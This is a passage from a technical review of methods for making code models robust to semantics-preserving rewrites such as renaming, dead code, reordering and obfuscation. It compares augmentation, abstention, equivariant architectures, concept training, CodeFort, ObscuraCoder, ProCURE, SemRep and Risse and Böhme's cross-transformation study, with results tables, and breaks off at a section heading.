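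A model can also get every training variant right for the wrong reason. Suppose the rewriting tool always puts dead code under `if False:`, as in the dead-code variant of `ping_all`. The model can learn to ignore whatever follows `if False:` without learning that code that never runs can't affect what the program does. The lines under `if len(hosts) < 0:` never run either, but the model hasn't learned to ignore them. Pei and colleagues criticize augmentation for offering no guarantee. This matters for tasks such as malware detection, where an attacker needs only one variant that gets past the detector.

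This argument rules out a guarantee, but models may still learn something general from examples. All machine learning generalizes from a sample, and the networks that Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained on single rewrites were much more robust to sequences of five rewrites than networks trained without rewrites. So unless someone needs a guarantee, whether sampling is good enough is an empirical question.

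### Cutting the input down and abstaining

Bielik and Vechev studied type inference in JavaScript and TypeScript, where a network predicts whether each expression is a string, a number and so on. In their example, a function calls `parseInt(hex.substring(1), radix)`. When they renamed `hex` to `color`, the network predicted that the variable was a number and that `substring` returned a boolean. Each prediction depended on the whole program, so a change anywhere could alter it.

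They first let the network abstain. It gets an extra label, "abstain", and the loss on an example becomes

$$-\log(o \cdot p_y + p_{\text{abstain}}),$$

where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct type and $o$ is a weight. At the start of training, $o$ equals the number of types, so probability on the correct type counts for much more than probability on abstaining. Training then lowers $o$ towards 1. At that point the network loses nothing by moving probability from the correct type to "abstain", and it gains by moving probability there from a wrong type. It therefore learns to abstain where it is unsure.

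The method next shrinks the input. The network reads a program as a graph, with edges for the syntax tree and for successive uses of the same variable, and information travels only along edges. Gradients show which nodes matter for a prediction. A solver then finds the smallest set of edge kinds that still connects those nodes to the place where the network predicts a type, and the method deletes all other edges. For the return type of `parseInt`, it might be enough to keep the function's name and the fact that it has two arguments.

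Whether an edge is kept depends only on its kind and the kinds of syntax node it connects. If the choice depended on the whole program, a distant change could alter which edges are kept, and the original problem would return.

Bielik and Vechev then train the network adversarially on the smaller graph, and they alternate between shrinking the graph and training until the graph stops getting smaller. The resulting network predicts only some of the types and abstains on the rest. They add its predictions to the programs as known facts and train another network on the remaining cases, using up to eight networks in all. The last network isn't allowed to abstain, so every case gets an answer.

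They also trained the same networks with adversarial training alone, which allows a direct comparison with exposure to variants. An example counts towards robust accuracy only if the network answers correctly on all of the about 1,300 modifications tried on it.

| Network and training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Share of the drop recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated graph network, ordinary | 86.7 | 52.1 | – |
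| Gated graph network, adversarial training alone | 86.1 | 57.9 | 17% |
| Gated graph network, full method | 87.7 | 67.0 | 43% |
| Graph Transformer, ordinary | 89.3 | 47.4 | – |
| Graph Transformer, adversarial training alone | 88.3 | 50.0 | 6% |
| Graph Transformer, full method | 86.6 | 62.3 | 36% |

The full method clearly beat exposure, but the test of exposure was weak because the search for bad variants sampled modifications at random instead of following gradients, and the training set contained only 1,000 programs. The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of the smaller graph, abstaining and using several networks. Some modifications, such as changing `2` to `7`, preserve the type but not the program's behaviour, so these figures cover more than semantics-preserving transformations.

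When Bielik and Vechev instead required the networks to make no mistakes, the graph Transformer's robustness reached 99.98%. However, abstaining counts as robust, and the model abstained on about 70% of the original cases. It stayed right on every variant for 90% of the cases it got right on the original programs, and sometimes abstained on the other 10%.

Cutting the input down partly answers the argument about unlimited variants, because changing code that has no remaining path to the prediction can't affect it. Bielik and Vechev point out that the remaining graph is sometimes small enough to check the prediction under every possible renaming, which would prove that the prediction is invariant to renaming. They leave such proofs to future work.

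Defenders of training on variants reply that reduction throws away useful text. A name like `radix` is a good clue that a variable holds a number, and the graph Transformer lost 2.7 points of standard accuracy under the full method, although the gated graph network gained a point. The risk is probably greater in other tasks. Whether `ping_all` is exploitable may depend on a check many lines away, and a method that learned to cut distant code would miss that check. Bielik and Vechev leave open whether their approach works beyond type inference.

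A model can also learn when to abstain without seeing any variants. In *Energy-bounded Learning for Robust Models of Code*, Bui and Yu (2021) trained networks to score unlabelled code from an outside collection in a different range from their own training programs. A low-confidence score then marks unfamiliar code. As a side effect, the networks became more consistent. Converting loops changed 23.0% of a Transformer's predicted method names after ordinary training, but 16.2% after this training. The large amount of extra code the networks saw could explain some of the improvement. Abstaining again meant giving up many predictions, since the chosen threshold rejected 64% of the test functions.

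### Building the symmetry into the network

Pei and colleagues' network, SymC, gives the same output however a program orders its independent statements, even before training. It is a modified version of the Transformer, a network that computes each token's vector as a weighted mix of information from all the others. Without position information, a Transformer can't distinguish `x = 2; y = x` from `y = x; x = 2`. The usual fix is to number the tokens, but then the network can also distinguish `x = 2; y = 4` from `y = 4; x = 2`, and may give these equivalent programs different outputs.

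SymC uses a program's dependencies instead of its line order:

1. A static analysis, which examines the code without running it, draws a graph of the statements. It connects two statements if one uses a value the other sets, if both set the same variable, or if one controls whether the other runs.
2. The network numbers tokens only within their own statement, so `a = b` still differs from `b = a`.
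3. The weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ is proportional to $\exp(q_i \cdot k_j + d_{ij})$. Here $q_i$ and $k_j$ come from the tokens' own vectors, and $d_{ij}$ depends only on where their statements lie in the graph.
4. The network averages the resulting vectors to make its prediction.

Swapping `x = 2` and `y = 4` doesn't change the graph, so every token keeps its vector and only the order of the vectors changes, which is called equivariance. The average of the vectors doesn't depend on their order, so the prediction is invariant.

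The guarantee covers only reordering. Pei and colleagues also tested SymC and two pretrained code generators from 2023 on five kinds of change that were absent from SymC's training data. The task was to predict a Java method's name, and the table gives F1 before and after each change.

| Change | Guaranteed for SymC? | SymC | WizardCoder | Code Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder statements | yes | 36.3 → 36.3 | 33.9 → 34.6 | 31.7 → 31.4 |
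| Rename variables | no | 38.9 → 37.5 | 36.2 → 36.1 | 46.1 → 42.6 |
| Convert loops | no | 37.3 → 35.7 | 37.9 → 36.6 | 41.4 → 39.9 |
| Flip boolean variables | no | 42.1 → 41.2 | 41.4 → 40.6 | 36.0 → 44.7 |
| Add an unused string | no | 34.7 → 34.2 | 35.8 → 35.0 | 42.9 → 42.8 |
| Convert `switch` and `if` | no | 37.2 → 37.2 | 38.5 → 37.9 | 43.0 → 42.9 |

On program changes that its guarantee doesn't cover, SymC lost 0.9 points on average and WizardCoder lost 0.7, so exact invariance to reordering didn't make SymC unusually robust to other changes. SymC did better against the program variants that Ramakrishnan and colleagues found by search, which changed 26% of its predictions and 51% of GraphCodeBERT's. But that search targeted a different, older network, and an attack aimed at SymC could change more of its predictions.

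Even for reordering, the guarantee improved consistency more than accuracy. Reordering changed 14% of WizardCoder's predictions, but its F1 rose slightly because the changes went in both directions. This inconsistency hardly matters to someone who only wants good average results, but it matters to a developer whose bug detector gives a different result after a harmless edit, and it matters a great deal when an attacker can choose the ordering.

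The usual objection to such architectures is that they cover very few kinds of transformation. The mathematics behind SymC requires every transformation to be reversible, which excludes deleting dead code because the deleted lines can't be recovered from the shorter program. Pei and colleagues think a looser theory could include insertions and deletions, and the present one could be extended to renaming.

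*Names Don't Matter* handles renaming through a different network design. The network runs a parallel copy of the computation for each interchangeable symbol, with shared weights, and averages the copies. Renaming the symbols only reorders the copies, which doesn't change the average. But this design doesn't handle differences in loops or dead code, and a network that treats names as interchangeable can't use the hint in a name such as `sanitized_host`.

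SymC's guarantee also depends on the static analysis. If the analysis misses a dependency, the network is guaranteed to treat two different programs alike. Pei and colleagues therefore made the analysis conservative, for example by treating any two statements that access memory as dependent, so the guarantee doesn't cover some harmless swaps.

SymC was not compared with a network trained on reordered copies. The nearest test used an otherwise identical network with ordinary relative positions in place of the graph distances. On a task that predicts which region of memory an instruction uses, SymC's F1 was 36.4% higher than that network's. This shows that the graph helps, but training the other network on reordered programs might have closed some of the gap.

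### Teaching concepts instead of showing variants

`if (p == NULL)` is still a null check after `p` is renamed to `q`. A model that first learns to recognise null checks might therefore depend less on names, even without training on renamed programs. In *ConceptCoder*, Rahman, Tong and Le (2026) tried this for vulnerability detection with seven concepts: null assignment, null check, pointer dereference, memory allocation, memory release, buffer access and bounds check.

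A static analysis tool labels every statement in the training functions with the concepts that apply to it. The model first learns to predict these labels, then learns to predict concepts and vulnerabilities together, using a weighted sum of the two errors as the loss. The vulnerability classifier takes the predicted concepts as its input.

Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned nine open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, including versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, StarCoder2 and Llama. On four types of memory bug, average F1 rose from about 66 with ordinary fine-tuning to about 72. On a wider dataset with 134 types of vulnerability, it rose from 55.1 to 58.5.

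For a harsh robustness test, they renamed variables and inserted library calls as dead code, using only names and calls that had appeared in the opposite class during training. For example, a vulnerable function received names that the model had seen only in safe functions. After ordinary fine-tuning, the nine models averaged an F1 of only 18.3 on these programs. This is good evidence for the critics' suspicion that models learn surface features, since a detector that had learned what the code does would ignore both changes.

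Concept training raised the average to 26.3. Every model improved, with gains ranging from 2.5 points (CodeLlama-7B) to 15.2 points (Qwen2.5-Coder-3B). The increase in the average recovers about 17% of the drop if the transformed functions came from the four-type dataset, or about 22% if they came from the wider one. If they came from the four-type dataset, the gap between original and transformed programs hardly narrowed, because standard F1 also rose by 6 points.

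It is also unclear how much the security concepts contributed. Rahman and colleagues trained a version on labels that have little to do with memory bugs, such as loop headers and constant assignments. On the four-type dataset, this version achieved about three quarters of the gain in standard F1. Statement labels of any kind seem to help, perhaps because they give the model much more feedback than one label for the whole function.

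The main practical objection is that someone has to produce the labels. None of the seven concepts describes the flaw in `ping_all`, where unchecked text reaches a shell, so a detector for that flaw would probably need new concepts and a tool to find them. The gain on 134 types of vulnerability suggests that a short list of concepts can help detect many bugs it wasn't written for. But when Rahman and colleagues turned to predicting which branch a program takes, they had to define 12 new concepts and run the training programs to get the labels. Average F1 on that task rose only from 85.3 to 86.5.

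Rewriting the training functions would need no concept labels and is an obvious alternative on this test. The test relies on names that occur in only one class, and giving training functions random names from a shared pool would directly break the link between name and class. Rahman and colleagues compared their robustness results only with ordinary fine-tuning, so simple renaming might have done as well or better.

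## Whether the methods carry over to models that write code

A code generator makes a prediction for every token, and a correct completion of the renamed `ping_all` has to use the new names. Training for invariance would teach the model wrong predictions at the tokens where those names appear.

Variants also differ in length. If dead code adds 12 tokens near the top of `ping_all`, the original's 30th token becomes the variant's 42nd, so a loss that compares the model's predictions on the two versions requires a mapping between their token positions.

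An encoder trained on programs with dead code learns to ignore it, as intended. But a generator learns by predicting every token of its training text, so the same programs also teach it to write `if False:` blocks. If the training prompts contain typos, it may learn to write those too.

### Lining up a program with its variant

*CodeFort*, published by Amazon researchers in 2024, tries to address all three problems. The researchers fine-tuned the Python versions of CodeGen with 350 million, 2 billion and 6 billion parameters. CodeGen is a family of open code generators, now several generations old.

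They sort changes to a prompt by whether the original completion still works. If it does, as after someone inserts dead code, the change is context-free, and the model should be invariant to it. If the completion has to change to match the prompt, as with renaming, the change is context-sensitive, and the model should be equivariant to it. The changes come from four classes in the ReCode benchmark: rewording the docstring (the English description at the top of a function), altering the function's name, rewriting the syntax, and changing the formatting.

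For each training program, the researchers make a copy with at most two changes and record which tokens each change affected. This is the loop from `ping_all` after they rename `i` to `b` and insert dead code:

| Original | Perturbed copy | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| `for` | `for` | unchanged |
| `i` | `b` | context-sensitive |
| `in range(len(hosts)):` | `in range(len(hosts)):` | unchanged |
| – | `if False: print("all hosts down")` | context-free |
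| `os.system("ping -c 1 " + hosts[` | `os.system("ping -c 1 " + hosts[` | unchanged |
| `i` | `b` | context-sensitive |
| `])` | `])` | unchanged |

The unchanged tokens appear in the same order in both versions, so the tenth unchanged token in one always matches the tenth in the other.

The marks make it possible to leave dead code and typos out of the loss. If $\tilde x$ is the perturbed copy and $m_i$ is the mark on its $i$-th token, the masked loss is

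$$L_{\text{masked}} = -\sum_{i:\; m_i \neq \text{context-free}} \log p(\tilde x_i \mid \tilde x_{<i}).$$

The model still uses the dead code as context when predicting later tokens, but it isn't trained to generate it. Renamed tokens stay in the loss. This makes sense for the second `b`, which the model can copy from the loop header. But nothing before the first `b` points to that name, so including it in the loss slightly encourages odd names.

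In these experiments, plain augmentation replaces a quarter of the programs in each batch with perturbed copies. Batch augmentation keeps the originals and adds the copies to the same batch.

Logit pairing, a method adapted from classifiers, compares the model's predictions at matching unchanged tokens. For the token `os`, the model produces one probability distribution after the original loop header and another after the header and the dead code. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, which is zero when they agree:

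$$L_{\text{pair}} = \sum_{k} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid \tilde x_{<\tilde u_k}) \,\big\|\, p(\cdot \mid x_{<u_k})\big).$$

Here $u_k$ and $\tilde u_k$ are the positions of the $k$-th unchanged token in the original and the copy. Suppose the model gives `os` a probability of 0.9 in the original but 0.3 after the dead code, and in each case gives the rest to the same other token. The penalty is then $0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.9} + 0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.1} \approx 1.03$. Logit pairing skips the renamed tokens because the correct predictions for them differ between the two programs.

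Name dropout is meant to make the model rely less on particular names, so that renaming affects it less. It hides a tenth of the variable and function names from the model's attention and penalises any resulting change in its predictions at unchanged tokens.

The researchers also tried three contrastive losses:

- The sequence-level loss averages the model's final-layer vectors over a whole program and contrasts these averages much as ContraCode and ContraBERT contrast encoder vectors.
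- The token-level loss pulls together the vectors at matching unchanged tokens and pushes apart those at different positions in the same program.
- The name-level loss pulls together all occurrences of one name, such as `i`, and pushes them away from other names, such as `hosts`.

The final recipe combines masked batch augmentation, logit pairing and name dropout, with no contrastive loss.

### Large gains on dead code, none on renaming

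The test set had 1,138 short Python exercises with unit tests, from the HumanEval and MBPP benchmarks. For each kind of change, the model had to solve all ten random versions of a problem to get credit. In the syntax and format tests, the prompt also included the first half of the correct function. These are the pass rates for the 6-billion-parameter model in percent, with the last five columns showing the worst of ten:

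| Training | Original prompts | All changes | Docstring | Function name | Syntax | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 44.34 | 13.71 | 12.83 | 14.36 | 2.20 | 25.47 |
| Fine-tuning on unperturbed code | 47.27 | 20.19 | 20.21 | 22.18 | 2.58 | 35.80 |
| Plain augmentation | 45.30 | 28.06 | 20.51 | 21.88 | 27.66 | 42.18 |
| Full method | 45.54 | 29.56 | 23.13 | 22.53 | 27.70 | 44.87 |

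Extra training on unperturbed code raised robust accuracy by 6.5 points without showing the model any variants, so it is the right baseline for the full method. The full method raised robust accuracy by 9.4 points over that baseline, which is 35% of the drop, and lowered standard accuracy by 1.7 points.

Most of that improvement came from training on variants, since plain augmentation alone provided 7.9 of the 9.4 points for the largest model, 6.2 of 6.5 for the middle one and 3.1 of 5.0 for the smallest. The full method was significantly better than plain augmentation in 6 of the 12 combinations of model and class of change, and significantly worse in one.

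The jump on syntax changes, from 2.58 to 27.70, looks like a general improvement in handling rewritten code, but it comes almost entirely from one transformation family. Here are the worst-of-ten pass rates of the same model on each syntax rewrite:

| Rewrite | Unperturbed fine-tuning | Plain augmentation | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.46 | 52.99 | 53.16 |
| Dead code | 3.32 | 38.86 | 41.16 |
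| Dead code at the end of the prompt | 14.39 | 55.13 | 55.15 |
| Loop conversion | 50.35 | 50.49 | 50.81 |
| Swapped operands | 51.53 | 51.46 | 51.60 |
| Renaming, fitting names | 49.12 | 48.17 | 49.35 |
| Renaming, placeholder names | 49.28 | 49.05 | 48.14 |
| Renaming, random names | 37.07 | 37.07 | 36.03 |

In one example, dead code misled the baseline. The function should return true if all the numbers in a list differ, and the original prompt ended with the line that tests for this, `if len(data) == len(set(data)):`. ReCode inserted `if False: return True` below that line. The baseline added only `return False`, so the function could never return true. The model trained with the full method returned true inside the real condition and false after it.

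Random renaming lowered the baseline's pass rate by 17 points, and the full method recovered none of this. So the training made these generators much more invariant to dead code but had no measurable effect on equivariance under renaming. This fits the design of the losses, because both logit pairing and name dropout compare predictions only at unchanged tokens and leave the correct use of `b` to the ordinary next-token loss. All normal code already trains a generator to reuse the names in its context, so more of this training may add little. The pass rates also don't show why renaming hurts. The model may write the old name by mistake, or it may use the new name correctly but lack the information the old name carried.

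Training and testing used the same kinds of perturbation. This matters most for dead code, because a generator could learn to ignore only the blocks that ReCode inserts.

The method uses twice the usual memory for the quarter of training programs that have perturbed copies. The researchers ruled out adversarial training because it would take too much computation. They estimate that the published attack CodeAttack would need at least 4,096 runs of the model to produce one training example from a 4,096-token input.

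### Why contrastive losses did so little

The Amazon team tested the parts of the method separately on the 350-million-parameter model. They varied the treatment of context-free changes and used plain augmentation for context-sensitive ones, except in the first two rows.

| Training | Original prompts | Worst of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed fine-tuning | 23.67 | 7.52 |
| Unperturbed fine-tuning and sequence-level contrast | 23.80 | 7.79 |
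| Plain augmentation | 24.10 | 10.64 |
| Masked augmentation | 23.77 | 11.10 |
| Masked batch augmentation | 24.90 | 11.01 |
| The same with logit pairing | 24.67 | 11.48 |
| The same with logit pairing and sequence-level contrast | 24.64 | 11.51 |
| The same with logit pairing and token-level contrast | 23.52 | 11.18 |

Masking and logit pairing each raised robust accuracy by half a point. Batch augmentation also helped by about half a point when the share of perturbed code was equal, at 20%, where masked augmentation scored 10.48. In parallel runs on context-sensitive changes, name dropout added 0.2 points and the name-level contrastive loss added 0.1, and using both was no better than using either alone.

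The sequence-level loss added 0.27 points when the model saw perturbed code only through that loss, and 0.03 points when it was added to the other methods. In He and colleagues' ablation on encoders, a loss of the same general kind added 2.3 to 4.5 points beyond the gain from exposure to perturbed code.

The most likely reason for the difference is that the two kinds of model use their vectors differently. An encoder's output is its vector for the program, so moving two programs' vectors closer directly changes whether a clone detector matches them. A generator predicts the next token from the vector at the last position and never uses the average of its vectors. Two programs can have nearly the same average over 500 positions while their vectors at the last position differ.

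The contrastive loss can also conflict with the task. Bringing `ping_all` and its renamed copy together rewards the model for discarding names, and a generator needs those names to finish the function. Liu and colleagues saw a similar conflict when ContraBERT, trained with the contrastive loss alone, became much worse at translating Java into C#.

This doesn't explain why the token-level loss failed, since that loss acts on the vectors that produce the next token. It may have failed because of its choice of negatives. Two positions in a program often have the same correct next token, such as an opening bracket, but the loss still pushes their vectors apart.

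Batch size may also matter. ContraBERT compared each program with tens of thousands of others, while the 350-million-parameter CodeGen model trained in batches of 512. *CodeFort* notes that the sequence-level loss needs large batches, which are hard to use with big models. All of this evidence comes from one small model with every loss weighted equally, so a better-tuned contrastive loss might still help a generator. But logit pairing is a similar method that suits generators, because it brings together the model's predictions instead of its vectors, and only where they should agree.

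### Restoring the original program

A generator can also learn from variants by taking them as input and writing something else. *NatGen* (Chakraborty, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) rewrote functions in eight languages into forms that few programmers would choose, then trained a model to recover the originals. The rewrites converted loops, added dead code, swapped operands and if/else branches, introduced confusing shorthand, and replaced names with placeholders. The training started from CodeT5, which reads its complete input before writing any output.

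This avoids two of the generator's difficulties. The target is always code that a person wrote, so the model is never trained to write dead code. No alignment is needed either, because the loss applies only to the output.

For renaming, however, the training teaches the opposite of what completion requires. The model learns to replace `v0` with `hosts`, whereas a correct completion of the renamed function has to keep using `v0`. Restoring names was also the hardest task, with the model reproducing the original exactly in only about 40% of cases, compared with about 99% for dead code. Many programs with other sensible names would count as failures by this measure, and the renamed programs the model restored still matched 92% of the original's data flow on average. The dead-code score may overstate the model's ability, because the blocks Chakraborty and colleagues inserted follow a simple formula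 that the model could learn to spot.

After fine-tuning, the model was slightly better than CodeT5 at most tasks. It translated 66.2% of Java functions into C# exactly, compared with 65.9% for CodeT5, and 67.3% of C# functions into Java, compared with 66.0%. Its advantage was clearer with only a few hundred fine-tuning examples. These results are evidence that the training task makes a model better at generating code, but none of Chakraborty and colleagues' research questions was about whether it also makes the model more robust to rewritten prompts.

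### Pretraining on obfuscated code

*ObscuraCoder* (Paul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) added variants to pretraining. Its tool obfuscates programs in seven languages by replacing up to 90% of the names with placeholders such as `VAR_0` and `FUNC_3`. In about a quarter of the programs, it also replaces the names of imported libraries. This stops the code from running but may help the model learn what a library does from how programs use it. The tool produced about 55 million pairs of original and obfuscated programs.

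Each pair appears in the training text as one document, with the original first in half of the documents and the obfuscated version first in the rest. The text also contains obfuscated programs on their own. The model trains on every token, with no masking. To write the obfuscated version after the original, it has to replace each name the same way everywhere it occurs, as the equivariance equation requires. When it reads obfuscated code alone, it has to continue a program whose names carry no meaning.

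Paul and colleagues trained models of 255 million to 2.8 billion parameters from scratch on about 272 billion tokens. The baseline of each size trained on the same number of tokens, with a second copy of the ordinary code replacing most of the obfuscated pairs. This is close to the comparison with repeated programs that the early work on augmentation lacked. The two datasets may not be perfectly matched, because the obfuscated pairs deliberately included all the available accepted solutions to programming contests, which resemble the test problems.

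The table shows pass rates for the 2.8-billion-parameter models. The ReCode columns use HumanEval problems with five random versions of each change, and the last column shows results on ordinary code completion, averaged over five languages.

| Training | ReCode format | ReCode syntax | ReCode function name | Ordinary completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | 34.70 | 26.20 | 14.72 | 16.70 |
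| Ordinary pretraining, then obfuscated pairs | 35.65 | 26.86 | 15.85 | 17.92 |
| Predicting only the hidden names | 37.92 | 29.10 | 16.69 | 20.32 |
| Full obfuscation training | 45.29 | 35.97 | 20.11 | 23.55 |

Pass rates on changed prompts rose by 5 to 11 points, but these gains don't show that the model became less sensitive to the changes. Full obfuscation training raised the three ReCode scores by 31%, 37% and 37% relative to ordinary pretraining, and raised ordinary completion by 41%. The 1.2-billion-parameter model also gained proportionally more on ordinary completion than on any of the ReCode classes. A method that simply produced a better programmer would give this pattern. The large gain on formatting changes points the same way, since obfuscating names gives a model no obvious practice with line breaks. (The ordinary tests cover several languages and ReCode only Python, so the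 proportions are a rough guide.)

The third row uses the objective of DOBF, an earlier model, which trains only on a list of the original names and not on either version of the program. It achieved about a third of the gain on ReCode. Writing out the whole program evidently teaches the model more, though it also trains it on many more tokens.

Adding the pairs after ordinary pretraining had almost no effect. Paul and colleagues conclude that a model needs obfuscated code early, which would make existing generators hard to repair. But the amount of training may matter more than the timing, because the late training used only 8 billion tokens of pairs, while the full method used 88 billion tokens of pairs and obfuscated programs. The CodeGen results show that late training can work very well for dead code, at least when the test uses the same kind of dead code.

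Paul and colleagues hope that developers of frontier models will add obfuscated code to their pretraining data. Public training reports for leading code models seem to contain little or no information about it, so it is hard to know whether any developer has done so.

### Training on the tokens that have to change

*Improving Code Understanding in Large Language Models through Concept-Aware Consistency Learning* (Ren, Hu and colleagues, 2025) deals with equivariance much more directly. Its method, ProCURE, uses five rewrites: swapping if and else branches, changing how a value gets from where it is set to where it is used, reordering independent statements, giving variables random names, and shuffling existing names among variables.

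GPT-5 wrote the variants. An automatic check rejected copies and syntax errors, and used unit tests to decide most of the doubtful cases. It accepted some variants without running them, including those with the same control flow as the original, so it could miss an error such as one misnamed variable. Such errors are probably uncommon, because two annotators who reviewed 400 cases almost always agreed with the check's decisions. The final set contains 33,203 variants of 8,285 programs.

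ProCURE splits each program into a prompt and a completion, and rewrites both. On original programs it uses the ordinary loss. On variants it counts only the completion tokens that the rewrite changed:

$$L_{\text{token}} = -\sum_{j} \delta_j \log p(o_j \mid o_{<j}, \text{prompt}),$$

where $o_j$ is the $j$-th token of the rewritten completion, and $\delta_j$ is 1 if the rewrite changed that token and 0 otherwise. For the renamed `ping_all`, the loss covers `v0` and `v1` and ignores the rest of the line. A smaller term encourages the model to pay attention to changed tokens when it writes later ones.

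This is almost the reverse of masking in CodeGen's training, where the mask removes tokens that the model shouldn't learn to write. Under ProCURE, a rewrite that leaves the completion unchanged adds nothing to either loss term. The special losses therefore train equivariance and leave invariance to other parts of the training.

Ren and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, StarCoder 7B and CodeLlama 13B, all released in 2023 or 2024. They used half of the programs for training and half for testing. Their consistency score is the share of problems that a model solves in every version, out of those it solves in at least one. These are averages over the four models:

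| Training | Original prompts solved | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1 | 31.6 |
| Fine-tuning on originals | 49.4 | 33.4 |
| Fine-tuning on originals and variants, ordinary loss | 57.2 | 38.3 |
| *CodeFort* | 58.0 | 42.9 |
| ProCURE | 63.4 | 49.5 |

ProCURE raised the consistency score by 16 points over fine-tuning on the original programs. Training on the variants accounted for about 5 of those points, and the special losses for the other 11. The token loss contributed most of the 11, since removing it lowered the score by almost 10 points, while removing the attention term lowered it by 2. This is the best evidence that a model that writes code needs more than augmentation, and that the extra training should concentrate on what has to change.

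The score reflects accuracy as well as consistency. A model with an independent 80% chance of solving each of six versions of a problem would score 26, and one with a 90% chance would score 53. Some of ProCURE's gain must therefore come from its higher success rate on ordinary prompts. The comparison with the Amazon method may also be uneven, because ProCURE trained on the same five rewrites that the test used, while Ren and colleagues describe the Amazon method as using its own perturbations.

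### Rewarding equivalent programs

Instead of giving the model a finished variant, *SemRep* (March 2026) makes the model write one. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own attempts and training makes the better ones more likely. In the first stage, the reward for a rewritten program $C'$ of an original $C$ is

$$R = \alpha\,[\,C' \text{ compiles}\,] + \beta\,[\,C' \text{ gives the same test outputs as } C\,],$$

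where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the second stage, the model also earns a reward for carrying out an editing instruction, such as making a function run its requests in parallel. When the trained model edits code, it first writes an equivalent version and then makes the edit.

The reward here depends on what the whole program does, so tokens don't have to line up. The model can rename a variable as long as it does so everywhere, which the tests enforce without any special loss. But if the tests cover only half of a function, the model can break the other half and still get the full reward. Training rejects exact copies but allows trivial changes, such as a new comment or variable name, and the reward is no higher for a more extensive rewrite.

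The main experiments used QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from 2025. The baseline received the same total training steps, all on editing, to keep the comparison fair. The robustness test applied ReCode-style changes to problems from EditBench, a benchmark of real editing requests. Consistency is the share of problems whose result stayed the same after these changes.

| Model | Original problems | Changed problems | Consistency |
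|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 50.93 | 47.22 | 76.85 |
| QwQ-32B, trained on editing only | 53.70 | 50.93 | 75.00 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 57.41 | 53.70 | 83.33 |
| *SemRep* | 57.41 | 53.70 | 88.89 |

The two accuracy columns show no gain in robustness, since *SemRep* lost 3.7 points on the changed problems and the editing-only baseline lost 2.8. Consistency was 13.9 points higher for *SemRep* than for the baseline. The percentages imply a test of 108 problems, so results changed on 12 for *SemRep* and 27 for the baseline. The paper's headline figure of 6.7% matches the relative gap to o4-mini, not the gap to the baseline.

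Some of those changes were probably variation between runs, which could have been measured by repeating runs on the unchanged problems, as Mahmud and colleagues did. It is also unclear whether the training or the extra step at editing time produced the gain. Writing an equivalent program first may turn oddly written code back into a familiar form before the edit begins, in which case the extra step would have to run on every request.

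## Whether the gains reach transformations not seen in training

Nobody can train a model on every way of rewriting a program, so the value of robustness training depends on whether it also helps with changes that the training left out. An "unseen" transformation can be new in several ways:

| What is new | Training variants of `ping_all` | Test variant |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | `hosts` becomes a random string | `hosts` becomes a different random string, or `sanitized` |
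| Combination | renaming in one copy, a while-loop in another | renaming and a while-loop together |
| Family | renaming only | dead code |
| Language | a while-loop in the Python function | a while-loop in the same function written in C++ |
| Natural refactoring | automatic rewrites of any kind | a colleague's tidier version, which loops with `for host in hosts` |

Most of the results so far belong in the first two rows. ProCURE, for example, used the same five rewrites in training and testing, but applied them to different programs. Ramakrishnan and colleagues' five-step attacks and He and colleagues' test programs combined familiar rewrites in new ways. Training on Java and Python also led to gains in C and C++ in He and colleagues' tests. Pei and colleagues tested families of rewrites not seen in training, but their model, SymC, was no more robust to them than an ordinary code generator.

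Tests also use a narrow range of transformations. Asgari and colleagues warn that tests relying mostly on renaming, dead code and control flow may miss weaknesses that only more complex changes would expose.

### Training on one transformation, testing on another

For a direct test of new families, Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, paired every training transformation with every test transformation. The study appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2024. It used six pretrained models from the early 2020s and two datasets of C and C++ code, Devign and VulDeePecker. There were 11 transformations:

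- Renaming: give the parameters random names, or rename the function.
- Reordering: change the order of the parameters (harmless only if every call changes too), or move the body into a separate function.
- Insertion: add code that never runs, a comment, white space, a call to a newly defined function that returns nothing, or code from the training set as a comment.
- Removal: delete all comments.
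- Random: apply one of the other ten to each function.

For each model and dataset, Risse and Böhme trained one version on the original functions and 11 on transformed ones. Testing each of these 11 on every transformed test set gives 11 pairings in which the training and test transformations match and 110 in which they differ.

UniXcoder scored 69.3% on the original Devign functions. When it had trained only on original code, transforming the test functions lowered its score by an average of 4.3 points. Training on the transformation used in the test reduced this drop to 1.1 points, but training on a different transformation increased it to 5.0 points, which is worse than no augmentation.

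The table gives the average number of points the six models lost, relative to the untreated model's score on the original test functions. The three figures in each cell are for training on original code, on the same transformation and on a different one.

| Model | Devign, accuracy | VulDeePecker, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 4.3 / 1.1 / 5.0 | 2.8 / 1.2 / 5.4 |
| CoTexT | 2.2 / 1.4 / 3.0 | 0.6 / 0.6 / 2.0 |
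| GraphCodeBERT | 1.5 / 0.6 / 2.1 | 9.3 / 0.6 / 9.1 |
| CodeBERT | 3.4 / 0.0 / 4.0 | 4.5 / 0.7 / 8.2 |
| VulBERTa | 1.7 / 0.4 / 2.5 | 8.2 / 0.9 / 7.3 |
| PLBart | 2.1 / 0.7 / 2.6 | 1.4 / 0.7 / 3.5 |

On average, training on the same transformation used in testing recovered 69.0% of the lost performance on Devign and 66.2% on VulDeePecker. When the training and test transformations differed, the performance losses were 30.2% and 77.5% larger, respectively, than without augmentation. Risse and Böhme conclude that the models overfit to the particular transformations in their training data.

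The 77.5% figure overstates the harm on VulDeePecker. Risse and Böhme average the models' individual percentages, so a model that lost very little to begin with can dominate the result. CoTexT's loss, for example, more than tripled, but only from 0.6 points to 2.0. The average loss rose 37%, from 4.3 points to 5.9, and two of the six models lost slightly less after mismatched training than with none.

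In a separate test, the six models averaged 43.4% accuracy at telling vulnerable functions from their patched versions, where guessing would give 50%.

### Sensitivity or lost accuracy?

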